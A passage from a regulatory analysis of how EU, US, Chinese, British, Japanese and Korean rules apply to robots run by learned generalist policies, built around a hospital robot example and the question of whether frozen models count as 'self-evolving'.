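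The "defined task" rule brings the idea of task-scoped certification into law, at least for self-evolving machines. But its effect depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. A definition as broad as "follow spoken instructions" would include lifting a patient on request.

Annex III also affects how staff choose a task. A machine with several operating modes that need different protective measures must have a selector that can be locked in each position, or another selection method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. The hospital robot needs different protection for laundry, corridors and patients, so a nurse's key or personal code would fit this requirement well. Letting a language model change the mode whenever it interprets speech as a new request would be hard to reconcile with the requirement.

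If one control device can trigger several actions, the machine must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, require confirmation. This seems even more important for a microphone that accepts any sentence than for the buttons and joysticks the drafters probably had in mind.

The emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A manufacturer can therefore design the robot to lower a half-standing patient gently after someone presses stop. For the corridor, Launer and Karrasch add that autonomous mobile machines need a permanent supervision function, such as remote control, and that the relevant safety functions must work without operator action.

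Authorities can ask for the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as text in a programming language that people can understand, so billions of weights don't qualify, and reading the code that runs them doesn't reveal why the arm moved. For a learned detector, a description of its capabilities, limitations, data, development and testing is more useful. The manufacturer must include this description where appropriate if sensor data control an autonomous machine's safety-related operations.

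### When an independent body must take part

For most machines, the manufacturer checks conformity alone. Annex I lists the exceptions. Part A contains six categories that always require a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Two of the six concern machine learning:

- **Point 5** covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their makers sell them separately, for example as a camera unit that detects people.
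- **Point 6** covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind that nobody has sold separately, "in respect only of those systems".

The manufacturer can choose between three procedures. In a type examination, the notified body examines the design documents and a sample machine, and the manufacturer ensures that every later unit matches the sample. Under full quality assurance, the notified body assesses and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. Under unit verification, the notified body examines each machine individually, which would suit a single custom-built robot better than a fleet of 500.

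The last words of point 6 limit what the notified body has to examine. If the hospital robot uses an embedded learned detector to stop the cart, the notified body examines the detector, and the manufacturer alone assesses the rest of the robot. If a conventional laser scanner stops the cart, point 6 doesn't apply. A notified body doesn't have to examine a policy that only performs tasks, even if the policy has 7 billion weights and accepts any instruction.

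This gives manufacturers an incentive to keep learning out of safety functions, in line with Reichwein's call for fixed limits. But to avoid the cost of a notified body, a manufacturer might leave out a learned detector that could recognise a person on crutches early enough to slow the cart gently. The rule also leaves some of the policy's most worrying mistakes without an independent check. For example, the robot could give water to a patient who must fast before surgery, even with its scanner and brakes working perfectly. The manufacturer must still address that hazard in its own risk assessment, but nobody outside the company has to review the result before the robot goes on sale.

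It may be unclear whether the policy performs a safety function in Task C, because a manufacturer could argue that holding the patient is simply the robot's job. Under the European Union's definition, a safety function has to serve a protective measure. If the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on the policy's continued support to prevent falls, that support is a protective measure, and the policy performs a safety function.

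The Commission can change Annex I, for example by adding a category for general-purpose robots. It must consider how severe and how likely the harm is, using evidence that includes accident data for at least the preceding four years. Hardly any accident data exist yet for robots running generalist policies, but the Commission may also consider other relevant information. Uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology is one of the grounds for placing a high-risk category in Part A.

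### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers frozen models, which stopped learning after training. Most models in use are frozen, including the hospital's checkpoint. Nearly every learned safety function needs assessment by a notified body if the term covers them, and hardly any do if it doesn't.

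Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the law covers systems that stop learning before they are sold. It considers a system's capability to adapt decisive, regardless of when the learning took place. Its list of covered systems includes pre-trained neural networks, models adapted from foundation models, and reinforcement-learning systems that developers froze after training. It reasons that these systems are unpredictable because of the way they learned, so freezing the weights doesn't make them predictable. Intertek sells assessments and would benefit if more products needed them.

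Launer and Karrasch take the opposite view and exclude a system that is fully trained ("austrainiert") and no longer develops. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five German testing companies, wrote the paper to argue that product laws such as the Machinery Regulation don't cover AI well enough to replace the EU's general AI law. A narrow reading supports that argument, although one might expect testing companies to favour the broader one.

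The wording fits the narrow reading better. "Self-evolving" suggests the machine changes itself, whereas a developer changes a checkpoint during training. Annex III also refers to the machine's "learning phase" and to an intended evolution during its lifecycle. Both make most sense for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

The strongest argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one leaves points 5 and 6 with almost nothing to cover. Section 1.2.1 forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules where this could be hazardous, and changing a safety function's rules usually could be hazardous. ISO/IEC TR 5469 likewise accepts continued learning only in AI that can't affect a safety function. A careful manufacturer would therefore rarely sell a safety function that continued to learn, and it would be odd to create two categories just for those. However, lawmakers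 sometimes impose strict rules on a practice because they want it to be rare.

The table shows what depends on the answer, assuming that the Machinery Regulation covers all the robot's tasks.

| Design | If frozen models count | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional scanner stops the cart, and the policy only steers | The manufacturer assesses the robot alone | The same |
| The robot maker's own learned detector stops the cart | A notified body assesses the detector | The manufacturer assesses everything alone |
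| The robot maker buys a learned person detector that another company sells as a safety component | A notified body assesses the detector | The detector's maker can assess it alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement |
| The manufacturer relies on the policy to keep holding a patient | A notified body assesses the policy | The manufacturer assesses everything alone |

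As the last row shows, the narrow reading would not require an outsider to examine a large learned model, even if that model were the only thing keeping a patient from falling.

A robot that fine-tunes its own weights overnight from the day's lifts has changed itself, but one whose manufacturer retrains the checkpoint and installs the new version twice a year has not. The distinction is less clear for a planner that keeps written notes about how each nurse likes things done and acts on them the next day. Its weights would stay the same but its behaviour would change, so a manufacturer couldn't rely on frozen weights alone to show that the robot isn't self-evolving.

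Manufacturers can't avoid the question by using a notified body just in case, because the Regulation prescribes the manufacturer's own internal procedure for machinery outside Annex I. A manufacturer could still pay for a private assessment, but this would not be one of the legal procedures. An unnecessary assessment wastes money and time. It is more serious for a manufacturer to assess its own robot when it should have used a notified body, because it has then followed the wrong procedure and may have to correct or withdraw the robot.

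#### The Commission's guide

The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation with an expert group. In November 2025, the plan was to finish it by 20 January 2027, preferably earlier, according to minutes from the European Commission (2025). The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, describe guidance on AI as still pending. The minutes confirm that Part A products must go to a notified body, but don't explain which models are self-evolving.

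The expert group endorsed the first four chapters of the guide on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. They cover protection against corruption of software and control systems, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. In October, the guide's editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, and the text on autonomous mobile machines was also unfinished. As of IBF Solutions' last update on 11 November, the complete guide was due by the end of the year.

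Even a finished chapter would not settle the dispute permanently, because the guide isn't binding. Member states made this point about an unclear rule on seat belts at the April meeting, and noted that courts would ultimately apply the text of the law. Still, most manufacturers and notified bodies would probably follow a clear answer in the guide until a court ruled otherwise.

Manufacturers are unlikely to get more time to comply. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives asked to postpone several requirements, including those for self-evolving control systems. In April, the European Commission expected no delay to the rules on software corruption and control systems. It was also finishing a review of about 670 existing standards and planned to mark where they don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. A machine that already has a type-examination certificate under the old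 directive can get a supplementary certificate for the AI requirements alone, so the notified body doesn't have to repeat the whole examination.

### How the AI Act applies to robots

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product or a safety component of one, and that product requires a third-party conformity assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, training data and human oversight.

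Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A laws, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For those covered by Section B laws, very little of the Act applies directly, and lawmakers put the requirements into the product law instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026.

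The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), they must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until AI standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. The French organisation EUROGIP says the main practical benefit is that manufacturers should not need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

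TÜV AI.Lab warned in March that removing whole sectors from Section A would leave their AI unregulated for five to ten years, even in the best case. The final law addresses much of this objection. It moves only machinery, and the new requirements are due on the date the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to products. The deadline binds the Commission, however, and the requirements don't exist yet. For about the first 18 months, manufacturers will have only the Machinery Regulation's current provisions on AI.

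#### Could the policy itself be high-risk?

Regulation 2026/1744 also changes what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. AI used only for automation, convenience or better performance doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The policy that steers the cart automates a job, but if it fails, the cart could drive into someone. The policy could therefore be a safety component even though it performs no safety function. A manufacturer might argue that the scanner and brakes would prevent the collision, so the policy's failure alone endangers nobody.

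The policy would also have to meet the second condition. If the robot has no learned safety function, the Machinery Regulation doesn't require a third-party assessment, so the policy isn't high-risk under the AI Act, however badly it could hurt someone. The undefined phrase "self-evolving" therefore affects how both laws apply, and it will help determine which robots have to meet the new requirements in 2028.

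A notified body may have to assess a learned detector, but "in respect only of" that system. If this means that the whole robot requires third-party assessment, the policy might become high-risk just because the manufacturer added a detector to protect people. Otherwise, only the detector is high-risk. The second reading seems more sensible, but the two laws don't state how their conditions fit together.

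### Helping a patient stand

Task C may fall under the EU's medical device law, depending mainly on whether the manufacturer intends the robot for a medical purpose. The Machinery Regulation does not apply to a risk that a more specific EU law covers. Medical device law could then cover the risk of dropping a patient, while the Machinery Regulation would still cover the risk of hitting a visitor with the cart.

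Medical devices remain in Section A of the AI Act. If the robot needs a third-party assessment as a medical device and the policy is a safety component, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly from 2 August 2028. These requirements add more for medical devices than they would for machinery, since TÜV AI.Lab found no mention of AI in the medical device regulation. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where Section A product laws already give equivalent protection, so that manufacturers don't have to meet overlapping requirements twice.

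The hospital's single checkpoint could therefore be subject to two sets of rules. Any AI requirements for laundry and corridor tasks would come from the Machinery Regulation, while those for patient tasks would come from the AI Act itself. The manufacturer can combine the paperwork in one technical file and one declaration of conformity. But all the tasks share the same weights, so an update meant for fitted sheets would also change the high-risk system that holds patients.

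A manufacturer that sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new AI Act requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include robots for some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The European Union doesn't specify whether new weights are a significant change in design. If they are, a robot that went on sale in spring 2028 would lose its exemption if it received new weights that autumn.

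## What have authorities outside the European Union said so far?

The EU requires the manufacturer to show that a robot is safe before it goes on sale. In the United States, workplace law puts the main duty on the employer once the robot is in the workplace. China's industry ministry is planning standards for humanoids as a class of machine, and much of that work concerns what the robots can do. A company selling the hospital robot in all three places therefore has to satisfy authorities that regulate different things.

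### The employer's duty in the United States

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots. OSHA's *Robotics* lists general rules that apply to them, such as those on guarding machines and cutting off energy before repairs. Inspectors can also use the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. These duties are binding on the hospital, but not on the robot's manufacturer or the developer of its policy. They also protect only employees, so in Task C they cover the nurse but not the patient.

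The word "recognised" matters for a new kind of machine because some of its hazards are not yet widely known. A heavy cart knocking a person down is a familiar hazard, but until someone documents that a policy might treat a patient's gown as laundry, OSHA would struggle to show that the hospital should have dealt with that hazard.

In the technical manual for its inspectors, OSHA sorts robot hazards by application and by stage of use, such as installation or maintenance. It warns that a robot that lifts only 3 kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications. It also notes that artificial intelligence lets robots adjust their programming in response to their sensors, which can introduce hazards that employers need to address.

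OSHA describes a robot's movements as predictable if the objects and surroundings stay the same. That is reasonable for a welding cell, but on a ward the patient, the lighting and the nurse's wording change every time, so the hospital can rarely rely on such predictability.

The manual isn't a rule. But OSHA may use it to support a citation, including one under the General Duty Clause, according to the law firm Orr & Reno's article *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*. States with their own OSHA-approved programmes may set stricter requirements than the federal ones.

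### The 2025 national robot standard

OSHA refers employers to standards that industry committees write, and notes that these are "NOT OSHA regulations". The main standard for robots is R15.06. OSHA still lists the 2012 edition, although the trade association A3 (2025) has published a replacement, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

The new edition has three parts. Part 1 covers the robot and is for manufacturers, Part 2 covers the application and is for integrators, and Part 3 covers use and is for the companies that use the robots. Parts 1 and 2 adopt the international standard ISO 10218. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, reports that these two parts grew from 162 pages to 374. They state functional safety requirements that the old edition only implied, and they add cybersecurity. Neither A3 nor ANSI mentions learned control among the main changes.

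Parts 1 and 2 adopt ISO 10218, so they cover at most the hospital robot's laundry work. OSHA adds that makers of robots outside the standard's scope may still use its principles.

Part 3 may be the most useful for generalist policies, because these policies let users do part of the integrator's job. A future edition of Part 3 could require the user to control who may assign new tasks and to reassess the risk before the robot starts one.

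### Home robots, benchmarks and research

A robot that folds laundry at home is a consumer product. Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer can sell most products for adults without federal approval. It must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the government can then seek a recall. The first outside examination of a generalist robot's policy might therefore come after an injury. If the robot is meant to lift a sick relative, the FDA's rules for medical devices may apply instead, with review before sale.

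The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and doesn't regulate robots. Agility Robotics has offered to help NIST assess what humanoids can do, citing the agency's Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark project. A common benchmark would make it easier to compare Agility's robot, Digit, with its competitors, but it wouldn't by itself show how often a robot injures someone.

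The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which does research and cannot regulate, has come closer to addressing the problem than any other US federal body. On 23 November 2026 it asked the public which research on humanoids at work should come first, without proposing any rules. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes eight questions, including which tasks the robots could handle, which hazards deserve the most attention, and which tests would show how safe the robots are in realistic conditions. NIOSH notes that humanoids may run "updatable or adaptable software", and that experience with fixed industrial robots may not be enough to fully answer the questions this raises.

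### Bills in Congress and a county permit

Members of Congress have introduced several bills on robots, but mainly to protect American industry and national security:

- **National Commission on Robotics Act (H.R. 7334).** A commission would assess US competitiveness and recommend policy. Obernolte, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte at Robots Made in America*, suggests that humanoids could one day care for the elderly, which would involve work much like Task C.
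- **Humanoid ROBOT Act (S. 3275).** Federal agencies couldn't acquire humanoids with integrated AI from certain foreign entities, including suppliers to China's military, according to The Robot Report.
- **American Security Robotics Act (H.R. 8189).** This is another ban on federal purchases and use, as the law firm DLA Piper describes it.
- **GUARD Act (H.R. 9129).** Security agencies would review robots from adversary countries, and certain humanoid and four-legged robots could end up on a federal list of communications equipment that threatens national security, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026).

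The case for the GUARD Act rests largely on what happened with drones. Robbins (2026), testifying for the trade association AUVSI, told a House hearing that one subsidised Chinese manufacturer accounted for 96% of the drones detected in US airspace by the time restrictions arrived. This argument concerns dependence on a rival, so it doesn't address physical risks such as a robot from an approved country dropping a patient.

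San Mateo County in California has gone further than Congress in regulating how businesses use robots. In August 2026, its supervisors ordered a draft ordinance that KQED reported could make the county the first place to require permits before humanoids enter the workplace. The supervisors advanced the ordinance by four votes to none in September, but they have yet to hold a final vote. It covers robots that use cameras or sensors, run on lithium-ion batteries and work at least partly without human control near workers or the public.

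A proposal in San Mateo County would require applicants to disclose a robot's manufacturer, safety record and recalls, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *San Mateo County Advances Worker Protections for Autonomous Robots* (2026). Applicants would also have to meet requirements on batteries, privacy, accessibility and food safety, and plan for the workers the robot displaces. If the county adopts the proposal, these rules on the robot's use would be binding. But the safety record of a robot that has only folded towels would be little evidence of how safely it lifts patients, and an update could make even a relevant record out of date.

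### Should the rules be voluntary?

Agility Robotics wants federal policy to favour voluntary standards "rather than prescriptive regulation". Its *Industrial Humanoid Policy* warns against "arbitrary regulations that stifle creativity", while accepting responsibility for the people the company's technology affects. In March 2026, the company told a Senate committee that the fastest responsible route to general-purpose robots is to start in controlled environments and write industry-led standards from that experience. It added that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data".

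Agility sells humanoids and would bear some of the cost of binding rules, but its position has merit. If a law required PL e for any policy that handles patients, nobody would have a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. A rule that specified a particular test could also keep engineers working to pass it for years after they had found a better one.

Voluntary standards can still be slow. The last two editions of R15.06 came out 13 years apart, while Google DeepMind replaced its robot model in 15 weeks. Companies can also ignore voluntary standards, and the least careful companies are the most likely to.

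Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue for mandatory testing and certification, and for clearer rules on who pays for harm. They consider existing robot regulation poorly suited to highly autonomous systems that keep learning. They also cite reports of more injuries after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Such an increase could come from a faster pace of work as well as from the robots' mistakes, so it is weak evidence about the safety of learned control.

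Perlo and colleagues also support industry-led standards, to provide clarity until slower legislation arrives, so the disagreement is mostly about whether companies may opt out. A law could require every manufacturer to submit a safety case for each high-risk task and to report injuries and near misses, while letting standards committees choose the methods. Agility says the industry should provide such a safety argument, so it would have little reason to object in principle to submitting one. Mandatory reporting would also reveal incident records that companies now rarely share.

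### China's standards for humanoids

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft guideline in August 2026 that calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists capability testing, key technologies, platforms, applications and safety governance among the subjects. The ministry defines humanoids as AI-driven machines with human-like forms and capabilities that can perform complex tasks autonomously. This definition implies learned, fairly general control, whereas R15.06 is based on the industrial robot.

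The draft mainly concerns the robot, but it also proposes requirements for one application, work in structured and semi-structured industrial settings. A factory with marked routes would fit that description better than a hospital ward. The draft is a plan for writing standards and doesn't bind manufacturers. Consultation on it closed on 23 September.

China also approved six national humanoid standards in autumn 2026, which take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026), one sets general rules, and the others cover perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task execution, and simulators for testing. None is devoted to safety, though parts of them may include safety requirements. The perception standard is "recommended", which in China means voluntary unless a law or contract requires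 it. The others probably are too.

These standards divide the robot by technical function, which suits a robot with separate modules for seeing, planning and moving. But in a vision-language-action model, one network handles much of all three, so a tester may be able to measure only the combined result.

#### Does grading capability amount to grading safety?

The ministry wants a standard method for grading what humanoids can do. Gasgoo reports that a separate document on classifying the intelligence of robots and other embodied AI has reached the approval stage. Such grades would help buyers compare products, but they describe how well a robot performs, which an integrity level does not measure.

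Suppose a humanoid earns the top grade for patient handling by completing 1,000 test lifts without dropping the mannequin. By the zero-failure bound, it could still drop up to 0.3% of patients. At twelve lifts an hour, that would be up to 0.036 falls an hour, or 360,000 times the PL e limit. Even an accurate grade could therefore provide almost none of the evidence that a PL e function needs.

A higher grade can even mean more danger, as in the HazardArena tests, where more skilled policies also completed more of the hazardous tasks.

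Capability grades could still support safety if authorities used them as minimum requirements. An authority could bar a robot from handling patients, and limit it to work such as laundry, if it fails a basic test of noticing when someone is losing their balance. Passing that test would not prove the robot safe. Each task would need its own grade, because in a single overall grade, excellent laundry folding could make up for poor patient lifting.

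The ministry lists safety governance as a separate subject, so it doesn't appear to treat capability grades as a substitute for it. Its plan for unique robot identifiers may be more useful for safety than the grades. If the identifier linked each robot to a record of its current checkpoint, investigators could find out whether injuries in different hospitals involved the same checkpoint.

### Britain, Japan and South Korea

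British workplace law protects patients better than OSHA's rules do. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people who aren't their employees, including patients and visitors, as far as is reasonably practicable. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers to use equipment only for operations and under conditions for which it is suitable. A hospital that bought a robot for laundry would therefore need to establish that it was suitable for lifting patients before using it that way. Both laws are binding and regulate how the robot is used, but neither has specific provisions for learned control.

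Great Britain regulates the sale of machines under regulations from 2008, which implemented the directive that the EU is now replacing. Northern Ireland follows the EU's new Machinery Regulation, so the United Kingdom will have two sets of machinery law.

Japan and South Korea based their workplace rules for robots on fencing. Japan's Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires employers to install a fence or an equivalent if contact with a working industrial robot could endanger people. Since 2013, the labour ministry has let employers omit the fence if a risk assessment shows that contact poses no danger, or if the installation meets ISO 10218. The ordinance defines an industrial robot as a machine with an arm that moves automatically according to information in its memory. A generalist robot in a factory would probably count because its policy checkpoint is information in memory,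 although the drafters had stored movements in mind.

South Korea's workplace safety rules require a fence at least 1.8 metres high, with exceptions for installations that meet recognised Korean or international standards. Since November 2023, the country has also allowed delivery robots that pass a safety certification to travel on pavements, within weight and speed limits. This resembles task-scoped certification, but the task is much narrower than the hospital's three. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds duties for high-impact AI in listed fields, including healthcare. Folding laundry and lifting patients could therefore come under different rules even though one checkpoint does both.

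### Selling one robot everywhere

The table compares the main positions.

| Authority or rule | What it covers | Learned or general-purpose control | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | The employer's use of the robot | The inspectors' manual mentions hazards from AI | The duties are; the manual isn't |
| R15.06-2025 | Robot, application and use | Not among the main changes that A3 lists | No |
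| NIOSH | Research priorities | Mentions updatable or adaptable software | No |
| China's draft guideline | Mainly the robot, with some applications | Part of its definition of a humanoid | No |
| China's six standards | The robot's technical functions | One covers decision-making and planning | Probably not |
| British workplace law | The employer's use | No special provisions | Yes |
| Japanese workplace rules | The installation and its use | No special provisions | Yes |
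| South Korean workplace rules | The installation and its use | Separate AI law for listed fields | Yes |

ISO 10218 is the closest thing to a common standard across countries. The United States has adopted it as a national standard, and Japan and South Korea accept conformity with it as a reason to remove the safety fence around a robot. A manufacturer can therefore use much of the same evidence of conformity in several countries, but that evidence mostly concerns Task A, which has the lowest risk.

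The EU's rules and OSHA's conflict most over updates. In the EU, the manufacturer must foresee its updates and assess their risks. Under OSHA's rules, the employer has to deal with any hazard an update creates, even though the employer may not know that the weights changed. A manufacturer selling in both places would need to tell every hospital about each update and which tasks it affects, and let the hospital refuse it. If many hospitals refuse, the manufacturer has to support several checkpoints at once.

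A robot could be kept out of a market for reasons unrelated to its behavior. If Congress passes the GUARD Act, a Chinese humanoid might be shut out of the American market despite excellent safety evidence. An American company could likewise be shut out of the Chinese market if buyers there start to require capability grades that its customers elsewhere never ask for.

None of the rules in the table sets an integrity level for a robot policy used for tasks with different risks, or requires a manufacturer to retest a policy on patient handling after retraining it for laundry. The closest American precedent is the FDA's policy on products with several functions, under which the agency considers whether an unreviewed function could affect a reviewed one. NIOSH could consider the same question for workplaces. It is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, and commenters answering its question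 about realistic tests could point out that a humanoid tested on one task may run the same weights on a far more dangerous one.
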